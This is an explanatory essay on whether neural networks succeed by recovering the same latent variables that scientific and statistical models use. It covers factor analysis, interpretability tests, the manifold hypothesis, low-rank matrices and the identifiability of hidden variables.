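# Does machine learning work by finding the same hidden variables that scientific and statistical models use?

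## What does the claim say, and what would count as the same representation?

Machine learning fits computer programs to examples. Engineers set up a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function predicts the examples well. Nobody has to write rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. Scientists and statisticians also fit functions to data, but they usually work with a few quantities that somebody has chosen and named, such as the mass of a planet, a pupil's ability or a legislator's place between left and right. These are called latent variables because they don't appear in the data, though people use them to explain or predict it.

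Trained models also have hidden quantities. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each intermediate list is a representation of the input. Training shapes these numbers only indirectly, by reducing the error of the final prediction, and nobody assigns them a meaning. They may or may not match the latent variables of science and statistics. In June 2025, Rafael Kaufmann of the Gaia Network project argued that they do, and that this is why machine learning works.

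### DeLong's "function machines" and Kaufmann's reply

Kaufmann was answering the economist Brad DeLong. In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, a post of 24 June 2025, DeLong described large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as "function machines" that take in a string of words and return a next word. The training data are word sequences, each paired with the word its writer put next. English has more than a thousand billion billion coherent fifteen-word sentences, so a new prompt is almost never in the training data and the model cannot look the answer up. DeLong says it instead takes a kind of average over the next words of the training sequences closest to the prompt. Strictly, it averages over a compressed and smoothed version of those sequences, because the model is too small to store them all. He had expressed the same view two months earlier in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function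 View of MAMLMs* (his abbreviation for today's advanced machine-learning models), and had inferred that ever finer interpolation would probably run into limits. The technical version comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who compares language models to kernel smoothing, which predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases, with more weight on the more similar ones.

DeLong admitted that this puzzled him, because the models were doing things that, by his intuition, they "should not be able to do half as well as they do".

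Kaufmann replied under the post, and DeLong republished the reply a day later as *Carving Nature at the Joints*. Kaufmann wrote that the missing idea is "faithful representation". "Reality allows itself to be mapped in a low-dimensional latent space", meaning that far fewer numbers can describe it than people measure, and some ways of compressing observations are good maps. Kaufmann argued that this is why scientific and statistical models work. The central claim extends the argument to machine learning: "Brute-force ML works because (or to the extent that) it finds these mappings." On this view, language models work because training finds the same representations that people have in their heads as they write on the internet, or equivalent ones. Kaufmann supported this by citing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that separately trained networks converge on a shared representation.

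In a bracketed remark in the comment, Kaufmann allows that on "the instrumentalist view" the good mappings are mappings of "humanity's currently-known shared ways to describe and predict our observations of reality", and not of reality itself. An instrumentalist treats a theory as a tool for prediction and leaves aside whether its variables exist. If a network trained on human writing ends up with human categories, that supports the instrumentalist version of the claim, because the categories were in the writing. It is poor evidence that nature itself is divided that way. Better evidence would come from networks that reach the variables from raw measurements. A few lines later, however, Kaufmann goes beyond the weaker reading, invoking Plato and calling the carving of nature at its joints "an objective possibility".

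Kaufmann also treats causal knowledge separately, because a learner may have the right variables for describing the world at one moment without having learned which states cause which later states. He calls learning this much harder, and in some cases impossible without experiments. Language models avoid part of this difficulty because people have written down causal explanations of almost everything, and a model can interpolate between these "little stories", with results that depend heavily on the quality of the text. A network that held the right variables but the wrong laws for them would therefore not refute him, though by his own account it would be unreliable far from its training data. DeLong was less enthusiastic in his preface to the republished comment. He described the hope that the structure behind language would turn out to be the structure behind the world, and wrote that "so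 far, they largely fail".

### Three test scores and two abilities

A latent variable model small enough to calculate by hand can help show what "the same representation" could mean. *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (Blei, 2014) defines a latent variable model as a joint probability distribution over hidden and observed quantities. The modeller writes down how the hidden quantities would give rise to the observed ones, infers the probable hidden values from the data, and uses those values to predict new data. Blei's examples of hidden quantities include the ancestral populations behind people's genes and the true position of an object that appears as blips on a radar screen.

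Factor analysis is one of the older families of these models. Psychologists devised it to study differences between people, and its core idea, as *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* (2026) puts it, is that a small number of latent variables can predict a person's many particular responses. Suppose that pupils sit three tests and that two abilities drive their scores:

| Test | Weight on quantitative ability | Weight on verbal ability |
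|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0 |
| Word problems | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Essay | 0 | 0.8 |

In symbols, x = Lz + noise, where x is the list of a pupil's three scores, z is the list of the two abilities, L is the table of weights (statisticians call them loadings), and the noise is whatever is peculiar to one pupil on one test. We scale each score and ability to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We also assume that the abilities are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise, and that the noise is uncorrelated across tests.

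The model has consequences we can check against the scores. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) shows that two tests correlate only through the abilities they share. Their correlation is the product of their weights on each ability, summed over the abilities. Arithmetic and word problems therefore correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, word problems and essay at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and arithmetic and essay not at all. Without noise, every pupil's scores would also lie exactly on a flat plane inside the three-dimensional space of scores. With noise, they scatter around it. "Low-dimensional" here means that the scores lie on or near this plane. In other data the surface may be curved.

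A learner can be trained to predict the word-problem score from the other two, just as a language model is trained to predict the next word. The best forecast is 0.54 times the arithmetic score plus 0.40 times the essay score, and it accounts for about 45% of the variation between pupils (an R² of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Somebody who knew the two abilities themselves would reach 0.61, so the latent variables are useful for prediction. But a learner can reach 0.45 with two weights and no representation of the abilities, so good prediction alone does not show that it has found them. As the number of tests grows, the latent variables give a more compact description of how the scores are related. With a hundred tests, predicting each from all the others takes 9,900 separate weights, while the table of loadings holds 200.

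With only three tests, the psychologist cannot tell from the data what the abilities are. By Shalizi's count, the table of loadings has five free numbers, but the scores provide only three correlations to fix them, so infinitely many tables fit perfectly. Five tests would provide ten correlations for nine unknowns, but one could still rotate the two abilities into each other without worsening the fit.

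The history of the method also gives reason for caution. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were all correlated, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. If he was right, then for any four subjects, the correlation between the first and second times the correlation between the third and fourth should equal the correlation between the first and fourth times the correlation between the second and third. The equation held well in his data, and he concluded that general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls this inference logically fallacious, because a false model can have true consequences. The equation later failed on larger sets of tests, and psychologists added more factors. Blei makes a related point about mixture models, which sort data into clusters. They return clusters whatever data they are given, so finding clusters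 is no evidence that the data really contain them.

### Three claims in one sentence

Kaufmann's sentence about brute-force machine learning runs together claims that can be true or false separately.

The compression claim is that learners succeed by finding low-dimensional structure. A network would satisfy it by reducing the scores of a hundred tests to any two numbers that keep what matters for prediction. It is less clear how few dimensions count as low. DeLong's preface mentions "a handful", but the comment itself gives no figure. A handful looks too few for language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted millions of distinct features from the internal numbers of language models, though only a few are active on any one input. Such a description is still a compression, but it is very different from Spearman's single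 general factor.

The stronger shared-variables claim is that the structure is the one human descriptions use. This can be false even if the compression claim is true. For example, a network could predict pupils' marks well by summarising each pupil in two numbers that no psychologist would recognise.

The phrase "to the extent that" implies a further claim, the tracking claim, that the more closely a network's variables match the good human ones, the better it should predict. This is the boldest part of the comment and also the most testable, provided that somebody measures the match separately from the success, because inferring the match from the success would make the claim true by definition.

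The claim is also ambiguous about whose variables it means. Kaufmann begins with those of "our scientific and statistical models" and two sentences later is talking about those in the heads of people posting on the internet. These overlap but are not the same, so a language model could closely match the variables its writers use and match those of science only where the writers do. For example, the best predictor of an astrologer's next sentence involves the signs of the zodiac, which predict nothing about the astrologer's clients. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a real case, a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to be a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues treat that neuron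 as a model of the writer's state of mind. The neuron does not model whether the product was any good.

### Four tests of sameness

People use very different kinds of evidence to claim that a network "has learned" some variable. The four tests below are progressively stricter. Suppose a network has learned to fill in pupils' missing scores, and we want to know whether it represents quantitative ability.

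The weakest test is whether the variable can be read from the network's internal numbers. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple second model, usually linear, trained to compute the variable from those numbers. They fit the probe on some pupils whose ability they know and test it on others. A high score shows that the information is present in an easily accessible form, but not that the network put it in that form. In the example, a linear fit on the raw arithmetic score already predicts quantitative ability with an R² of 0.81, without any network. Li and colleagues therefore call a variable learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields it. They point out that this condition matters in practice, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

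A probe can also be accurate because it has learned to compute the variable itself, even if the network doesn't represent it. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. Another is to keep the probe simple, because a complex one may pick out features that the network never uses, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes.

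Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no list of variables in advance, rewrites a network's internal numbers as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it. The method is well suited to finding variables that scientists don't already use. But Barez and colleagues warn that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so an entry in one dictionary is only a candidate for a variable of the network.

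The next criterion is whether the network uses the information, since a representation can contain information that has no effect downstream. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues concluded that how well a probe performs does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. To test for use, researchers intervene on the network's internal numbers and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They may delete the direction that the probe reads, copy its value over from another input (activation patching), or push the numbers along it (steering). In the pupil example, if the network uses the factor model's variables, raising quantitative ability by one unit should raise the predicted arithmetic score by 0.9 and the word-problem score by 0.6, and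 leave the essay score unchanged. If the predicted essay score rises as well, the network is using something else.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds the philosophical requirement that an internal state represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. For example, if a model's internal number for a pupil is too high, its predictions for that pupil should be too high as well.

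Interventions also give incomplete evidence. If deleting a direction changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if it changes a great deal, the deletion may have damaged neighbouring information. A network can also represent a variable but misread it. *Represented but misread* (2026) splits a language model's judgement into encoding the cues and reading them out into an answer, and the failure can lie in the second stage alone. Success on one narrow set of inputs is weak evidence too, so Hugging Face's *J-Space* also calls for evidence that the same representation serves across different contexts.

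A stricter demand is that the two sets of variables convert into each other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A probe only converts the network's variables into the psychologist's. The network might hold quantitative ability along with fifty other things that matter to its predictions, and then the psychologist's two variables would be only part of its description. Requiring conversion in both directions rules that out, but we still have to decide which conversions to allow. Requiring a match neuron by neuron is too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs alike, or both unlike). No grouping of its neurons matched the obvious procedure of judging each pair and then comparing the results, but a simple rotation of one layer's numbers revealed it.

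A test that allows any conversion between representations is far too lax. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under mild assumptions an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They then built such maps for language models with random weights, using a task where the model must pick the right name to complete a sentence. The maps predicted the effect of interventions with 100% accuracy, although the models could not do the task. The conversion test is therefore informative only if the map's complexity is limited, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the limit. Most researchers require linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps sufficed as training went on, so the complexity of the simplest map that works may be a better measure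 of sameness than a yes or no.

Even when a short and exact conversion recovers a variable from a circuit's results, it can be unclear whether the circuit represents that variable. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit for the two-pairs task that computes whether the first pair is alike, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Those two results are always enough to work out whether the second pair is alike, but no part of the circuit computes this, and many people would hesitate to say that the circuit represents it.

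Kaufmann also needs the match to explain the network's success, which is a stronger requirement than the others. A network could pass the other tests and still predict well for another reason, such as having memorised cases. To show that the match explains the success, one would want networks with a closer match to predict better when size and training data are equal, and damage to the match to reduce accuracy. One would also want to be able to use the match to predict where the network will succeed on inputs that nobody has tried. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on such predictions, because an explanation of a competence should tell us what happens in new circumstances. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in 2025, who located the variables that a model used for a task and could then predict its behaviour on altered versions of the task. For example, the original task might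 be to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the procedure it already had.

Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret. A larger network with more data may match human variables better and also predict better, without either causing the other. And if a different set of variables predicts the network's successes equally well, we can't conclude that the network succeeds because it matches the human variables.

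## Why should data about the world depend on only a few variables?

Kaufmann's argument starts from the premise that the world is low-dimensional. If that is false, learners have no such structure to find, and their success needs another explanation. Machine-learning researchers call their version of this premise the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The hypothesis is that data with thousands of measurements per case lie close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) quotes Lawrence Cayton's 2005 statement that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high".

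Their simplest example is a set of 72 photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around a circle. Each photograph has 110,592 pixels, so it is a point in 110,592 dimensions, but only the camera angle changes between photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, captures 91.5% of the variation with 20 directions. Plotted along the first three, the photographs form a bent loop. One number is enough to place a photograph on the loop, but the loop curves so much that PCA needs many straight directions to capture it.

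The hypothesis must limit how much the surface can bend. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn, 2024) points out that a sufficiently contorted curve can pass through every point of any data set, so without a limit every data set would count as one-dimensional. Freeborn also distinguishes the local hypothesis, that a particular data set lies near a well-behaved surface, from the global hypothesis, that many real-world data sets do. Kaufmann's argument depends on the global hypothesis.

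If data depend on only a few variables, that helps explain how anything can learn from a feasible number of examples. Ten examples can put one in every tenth of a line, but the same coverage in 110,592 dimensions takes 10^110,592 examples. Whiteley and colleagues cite proofs that how fast several methods learn, including deep networks, depends on the dimension of the surface the data lie on, not on the number of measurements in each example. This supports the compression claim but not the shared-variables claim.

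### How hidden variables produce a surface

Whiteley and colleagues explain why such surfaces should be common without appealing to cameras or any other particular mechanism. In their model, each case i (a photograph, say) has a hidden location Zᵢ in a latent space, which for the car is the circle of camera angles. Each measurement j (a pixel) is a function Xⱼ on that space, which gives the pixel's brightness at every angle. The recorded value is

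Yᵢⱼ = Xⱼ(Zᵢ) + noise.

If the functions are linear, this is the factor model of test scores from the previous section. The general model treats the functions as random and assumes little about their form, mainly that their correlations change continuously across locations.

These correlations produce the geometry. For any two locations z and z′, let f(z, z′) be the expected product of Xⱼ(z) and Xⱼ(z′), averaged over all the measurements. By Mercer's theorem, each location has a list of coordinates φ(z), possibly infinite, such that multiplying the lists for z and z′ entry by entry and adding up the results gives f(z, z′). As z moves through the latent space, φ(z) traces out a surface. Each case's measurements are a noisy random projection of its point on this surface, and the randomness averages out when there are many measurements. Whiteley and colleagues called this a "law of large dimension"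 in an earlier version of the paper, *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (2022). They proved that PCA recovers the points φ(Zᵢ), up to a rotation or reflection, if the list of coordinates is finite, there are many cases, and there are many more measurements than cases.

The surface has the same connections as the latent space, provided that no two locations produce identical measurements, so a circular latent space gives a loop and a branching tree gives a branching surface. If, in addition, the correlation between nearby locations depends only on how far apart they are, then distances along the surface are a fixed multiple of distances in the latent space. Lecture slides by Marenco (2025), also titled *Statistical Exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a doughnut-shaped latent space. The resulting surface doesn't look like a doughnut when plotted three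 coordinates at a time, but distances along it are √2 times those on the original. With the car photographs, distance along the loop rises in proportion to the camera angle. The method also works on less tidy data, such as the activity of 5,821 genes in each of 5,000 flatworm cells, where it gives a branching shape consistent with the tree by which stem cells turn into specialised types.

But the model assumes the latent space. It shows that if a few hidden variables drive the measurements, the data will lie near a low-dimensional surface, but if there were a thousand such variables, the surface could have a thousand dimensions. Tengyao Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, also questioned whether the model describes a mechanism or is just a flexible mathematical representation, and whether anyone can test its assumptions. Freeborn notes that nobody has put forward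 a general argument for the global hypothesis, and the model provides at most half of one. The other half, a reason to expect only a few variables, has to come from knowledge of how the world produces data, and physicists have tried to supply it.

### Locality, symmetry and low-order equations

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out that a greyscale image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, can take 256 to the power of a million forms. Specifying an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would require a probability for each possible image, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters sort such images well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rules people care about are a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible rules, and that physics explains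 much of this simplicity.

They work with the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, which corresponds to energy in physics, and write it as a sum of terms in the measured values, their products in pairs, in triples and so on. For a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments, this sum could need an unlimited number of coefficients. Three properties common in physics cut the number down:

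| Assumption added | Coefficients | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low order: no products of more than two values | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Locality: only neighbouring moments interact | 2n | 2,000 |
| Symmetry: the same rule at every moment | 3 | 3 |

The basic equations of physics do have these properties. Their energy functions usually contain products of only two to four quantities.

Lin and colleagues add that the world often generates data in simple stages. In cosmology, for example, the hidden variables at the first stage are ones that scientists use. About ten cosmological parameters fix the statistics of density variations in the early universe. These variations shape the microwave radiation that reaches us, which the Planck satellite recorded in about a trillion numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that an ideal observer can work back from the data to the parameters one stage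 at a time without losing any further information, and they suggest that the layers of a deep network do something similar.

The argument is weaker for data further from physics. Lin and colleagues warn that if some of the variables go unrecorded, or the instruments record complicated functions of them, a simple law can produce data with no simple description. Most text and many photographs are like that. Lin and colleagues say only that drawings, text and music should resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions. The existence of a simple rule also doesn't explain how training finds it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that this is the more interesting question, and Lin and colleagues set it aside.

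A simple law can also produce data that is not low-dimensional. Lin and colleagues mention the instruction to generate a random string of a billion bits, which is one short sentence, although a typical result has no description much shorter than itself. Similarly, three coefficients can determine the statistics of the microphone's signal, but each recording still takes a thousand numbers to describe. In the test-score example, the loadings are part of the law, while the two abilities vary from pupil to pupil. Kaufmann's "low-dimensional latent space" refers mainly to quantities like the abilities, so an argument that the law has few parameters only partly supports his claim.

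### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Many scientific models have many parameters, and they often predict well even when nobody knows most of the values. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) explains this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change. Each eigenvector of the matrix is an independent combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions depend on that combination. Physicists call the influential combinations stiff and the others sloppy.

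Suppose that a model has parameters a and b and that we can measure only a + b and a + 0.9b, each with an error of standard deviation 1. The matrix is then

[2, 1.9; 1.9, 1.81],

with eigenvalues of about 3.81 and 0.0026. The stiff combination is roughly the sum of a and b, and the sloppy one is roughly their difference. Learning the difference as precisely as the sum takes about 1,450 times as much data. Equally, somebody who only wants to predict these two measurements hardly needs to know it. In the larger models that Machta and colleagues examined, from fields including systems biology, the eigenvalues fall off in roughly equal ratios over many powers of ten.

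Their clearest case is a particle on a line that at each step stays put or hops up to three places either way. Seven parameters give the probabilities of the seven moves. After one step, every parameter can be measured equally well from the positions of many such particles. After several steps, the separate probabilities are harder to distinguish, and the easiest quantities to measure are the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift and the rate at which they spread. These correspond to the three terms of the diffusion equation, which physicists already used. Machta and colleagues found the same in a 13-parameter model of a magnet. As they sampled its atoms more sparsely, only two combinations of parameters kept their influence: the applied magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature.

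This is a good argument for the shared-variables claim, at least in physics. A learner that sees only the blurred data can measure little except the quantities that physicists have named, so if it predicts well, a match with those quantities would be no coincidence. But the hierarchy depends on how the system is observed. Neither model has it at the microscopic scale, and Machta and colleagues say not to expect it when experiments measure parameters one at a time. The few variables are therefore the ones that matter at a certain resolution, which fits Kaufmann's instrumentalist reading better than the idea that nature has a single correct set of variables.

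*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression and distinguishes it from state-space compression, where a coarse summary of a system's current state predicts its future better than the microscopic details do. Something similar might happen in neural networks, which have millions of parameters or more. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. They varied the architecture, size, training method and random starting point, and saved 151,407 snapshots of the networks during training. They represented each snapshot as a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, using the probabilities it gave to the categories for all 50,000 training photographs. They then measured the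 distances between snapshots and looked for a map that preserved those distances.

Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in these distances, and 50 accounted for 98%. In a smaller experiment with ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, three dimensions accounted for nearly 84%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon rejoined the path.

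These dimensions describe how networks' predictions differ during training. They are not variables in the photographs, such as an animal's shape or the lighting, so the result doesn't show that networks find such variables. The shared surface also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new photographs. The simplest networks, which were fully connected, had a median error of 1.5% on the training photographs but 39.7% on new ones. The large residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, had median errors of 0.0% and 9.6%.

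### Theory building as manifold learning

Freeborn connects the two parts of Kaufmann's account by arguing that some ways of building theories in physics are special cases of manifold learning. For example, if we measure the positions of two pendulums joined by a string at ten moments, we get 20 numbers, but the usual model has only three parameters: two frequencies and a starting displacement. Its possible predictions therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a 20-dimensional space, and fitting the model means finding the point on that surface closest to the data.

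When a model has many sloppy combinations, the surface is shaped like a ribbon, long in a few directions and very thin in the rest. Physicists can simplify the model by finding the sloppiest combination, following the surface in that direction to its edge, removing the parameter that no longer matters there, and fitting the smaller model again. This resembles manifold learning, except that the physicist compresses the predictions of a more detailed theory instead of data. Freeborn extends the comparison to effective field theories, which describe particles at one range of energies and leave out details that matter only at higher ones. All these methods rely on redundancy in the systems they describe.

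If Freeborn is right, Kaufmann has good reason to explain the success of scientific models and of machine learning in the same way. But the two could still arrive at different variables. Someone has to choose what a manifold-learning program preserves, such as the distances between neighbouring points or the overall shape, and different choices give different coordinates.

### Low rank without few variables

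*Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) shows that a large table of data can compress well even when a few meaningful variables didn't produce it. Researchers often treat good compression as proof that such variables did.

A table of film ratings has a row for each person and a column for each film. It has rank 1 if every entry is a number for the person times a number for the film, and rank r if r is the smallest number of such products that can be added to give every entry. If only the two abilities determined scores on a hundred tests, with no noise, the table of scores would have rank 2. When real ratings are close to a low-rank table, people tend to say that each product stands for a genre.

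Udell and Townsend assume that each person has a list of N hidden numbers α, that each film has a list β, and that a function f(α, β) gives the rating. N can be enormous. The hidden numbers must stay within a fixed range, and f must be very smooth, with derivatives that grow no faster than geometrically from one order to the next. (They extend the result to functions made of finitely many smooth pieces.) For a table with m rows and n columns, they prove that some table of rank at most

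8 log(m + n + 1) × (1 + 2(Cᵤ + Cᵥ + 1)/ε)²

matches every entry to within ε times the largest size of f. The constants Cᵤ and Cᵥ depend on the function and the hidden numbers but not on the size of the table.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion to write each rating as an inner product of two extremely long lists of numbers, one for the person and one for the film. It then uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that a linear map can shorten all the lists to a length that grows only with the logarithm of the number of lists, while nearly preserving the inner products. Mathematicians usually construct such a map at random, so each entry in a short list is an arbitrary mixture of the entries in the long one, and there is no reason for it to stand for a genre.

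A similar theorem applies even to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, where the rows share no structure. If the table has a million rows and a million columns, the theorem's formula gives a table of rank about 104,000, about a tenth of the full rank, that matches every entry to within 0.1.

The theorem is weaker than the phrase "low rank" suggests. It limits the error in each entry, and the same guarantee would fail for some other measures of error. It is also informative only for very large tables. Even with both constants at zero and ε at 0.1, the bound doesn't fall below the full rank until a square table has about 40,000 rows. The proof's bounds on the constants also increase extremely fast with N. The theorem therefore guarantees that rank grows slowly as a table gets bigger, but not that a given table with many hidden variables has low rank.

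Udell and Townsend also ran an experiment with 1,000 hidden dimensions, in which they drew random points on a sphere and computed each table entry as exp(−‖α − β‖²). For the looser tolerances, the rank grew roughly with the logarithm of the table's size. Random points on such a sphere are almost all the same distance apart, so the entries cluster around 0.135 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. At the loosest tolerance, 0.03, a table with 0.135 in every cell would match about 99.9% of the entries, so the compression here works largely by discarding the differences between people.

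Still, Udell and Townsend call their theorem good news for people who design algorithms and "bad news for those who attempt to find meaning in low rank structure". For Kaufmann, it means that evidence of compression is not necessarily evidence of shared variables.

### When the truth is dense

The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, doubts that there is always a small set of true variables to find. He criticizes the "bet on sparsity", a principle that Trevor Hastie and colleagues named in 2001. In a sparse model, most possible effects are exactly zero. The principle is to assume sparsity, because if that assumption is false, no method will recover the underlying model without a great deal of data anyway.

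Gelman replies that in social science "no effects are clean and no coefficient is zero". Outcomes there depend on a continuous mix of effects, some too small to detect in any realistic sample. In that case there is no discrete model to recover, so nothing is lost by failing to recover one. Gelman still sees practical reasons to use sparse models, which can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable.

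Data can depend on only a few variables even when every measurement depends on all of them. If a hundred tests all depended on both abilities, so that no loading was zero, the scores would still lie near a plane. Gelman's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that different models find the same variables than against the claim that a few variables can summarise the data. If the truth is a continuous mix, two good models can summarise it with different variables without either set being wrong.

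Extra measurements can help a learner, so they are not necessarily a problem that it must solve by finding a few hidden variables. In *The blessing of dimensionality*, a post of August 2026 that repeats an argument more than 20 years old, Gelman argues that more predictors are more data, and objects to statisticians calling many possible predictors a "curse of dimensionality". Real predictors have names, orderings and groups. For example, measuring the brightness of a spectrum at 100 wavelengths is better than measuring it at 50, because the wavelengths have an order that a model can use. In a multilevel model, which estimates how effects vary within each group of predictors, a larger group makes that variation easier to estimate. Extra measurements also help in Whiteley and colleagues' theorem, where PCA recovers the surface more accurately as the number of measurements per case grows.

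Kaufmann's premise is best supported in physics and imaging, where a known process with few variables produces the data. Gelman also makes an exception for these cases, saying that things are surely different in chemistry, where one can look for the main compounds in a substance, and in reconstructing images of cars, stars or organs. The argument that many variables matter is strongest in social science. Udell and Townsend's warning applies to tables of tastes, topics and medical records that people explain with a few types.

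The evidence from biology is mixed. David Krakauer, in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (2023), groups biology with anthropology and economics as fields where compact mathematical theories are rarely as precise as those in physics, because evolution and culture accumulate historical accidents that no general law predicts. Yet the flatworm cells form a tree, and models of cell signalling have a few stiff combinations of parameters.

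The idea that data depend on only a few variables is even more doubtful for language, because none of these arguments shows that it holds there. Jonathan Falk, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, thought language models can express so much nuance because they represent words in about 14,000 dimensions. In Krakauer's view, a simple training process can build a model with the enormous number of parameters the subject needs, and that model can still contain low-dimensional regularities. Compact variables would then be part of what a language model learns, alongside a great deal that has no short description.

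## Does predicting well force a learner to recover the true variables?

Even when a few hidden variables produce the data, a learner may predict the data perfectly using different ones. Statisticians call a model's variables identifiable if the data determine them, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. Hidden variables often aren't identifiable, so predicting well isn't enough to find them. If they always were, any learner that predicted well enough would have to find them, and Kaufmann would be right wherever such variables exist. Several theorems specify what else a learner needs to find the true variables.

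### The rotation problem in numbers

Suppose again that two uncorrelated abilities drive three test scores, this time with simpler weights and no noise. Two different pairs of factors fit the scores equally well:

| Test | Quantitative ability | Verbal ability | General ability | Verbal tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Essay | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

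General ability is 0.71 times the sum of quantitative and verbal ability, and the tilt is 0.71 times the difference, verbal minus quantitative. These are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees. Like the original abilities, they have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

We can calculate the covariances of the tests from these weights, as we did the correlations earlier. For arithmetic and word problems, the original abilities give 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the rotated ones give 0.71 × 1.41 − 0.71 × 0 = 1. For arithmetic and essay, both pairs give 0. The variances also agree, at 1, 1 and 2. If the abilities follow a normal distribution, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution of the scores, so we could never tell which pair is right by testing more pupils. Abilities rotated by any other angle would fit equally well.

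The choice matters when somebody intervenes. A course that raised only quantitative ability by one unit would raise the arithmetic score by 1 and not change the essay score, while a course that raised only general ability by one unit would raise both by 0.71. We can't tell which kind of course is possible from the scores of pupils who took no course.

Different parameters can also give a language model the same predictions. In attention, a model weighs earlier words by their similarity to the current one, and two matrices determine that similarity. Shalizi points out in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that rotating both matrices in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged. So does applying any invertible linear map to the word vectors, provided one adjusts the matrices to compensate. Shalizi calls this "bad news for interpreting the parameters".

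In linear models, the trouble comes from the normal distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains how other distributions avoid it. Suppose each ability is spread evenly over a fixed range, independently of the other. The pupils fill a square when we plot one ability against the other. Relative to the rotated axes, the square is a diamond, so a pupil with an extreme general ability must have a tilt near zero. The rotated factors are therefore uncorrelated but dependent, and we can detect this with enough data. If the abilities are normally distributed, the pupils form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

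Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. A sum of independent variables tends to look more normal than its parts, so ICA searches for the combinations of measurements that look least normal. If the hidden variables are independent and non-normal, and the measurements are linear mixtures of them, ICA recovers them up to order, sign and scale.

### Why independence is not enough in nonlinear models

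The guarantee does not hold for curved relationships, which neural networks can represent. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised in 1999. For example, given people's heights and weights, we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and the two together still determine weight. Height and the percentile are therefore two independent hidden variables that account for the data perfectly.

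Weight and relative height do so equally well, as does almost any smooth mixture of height and weight paired with the matching percentile. We can also stretch each variable to give it any distribution we like, so assuming in advance that the true variables are, say, evenly spread doesn't help.

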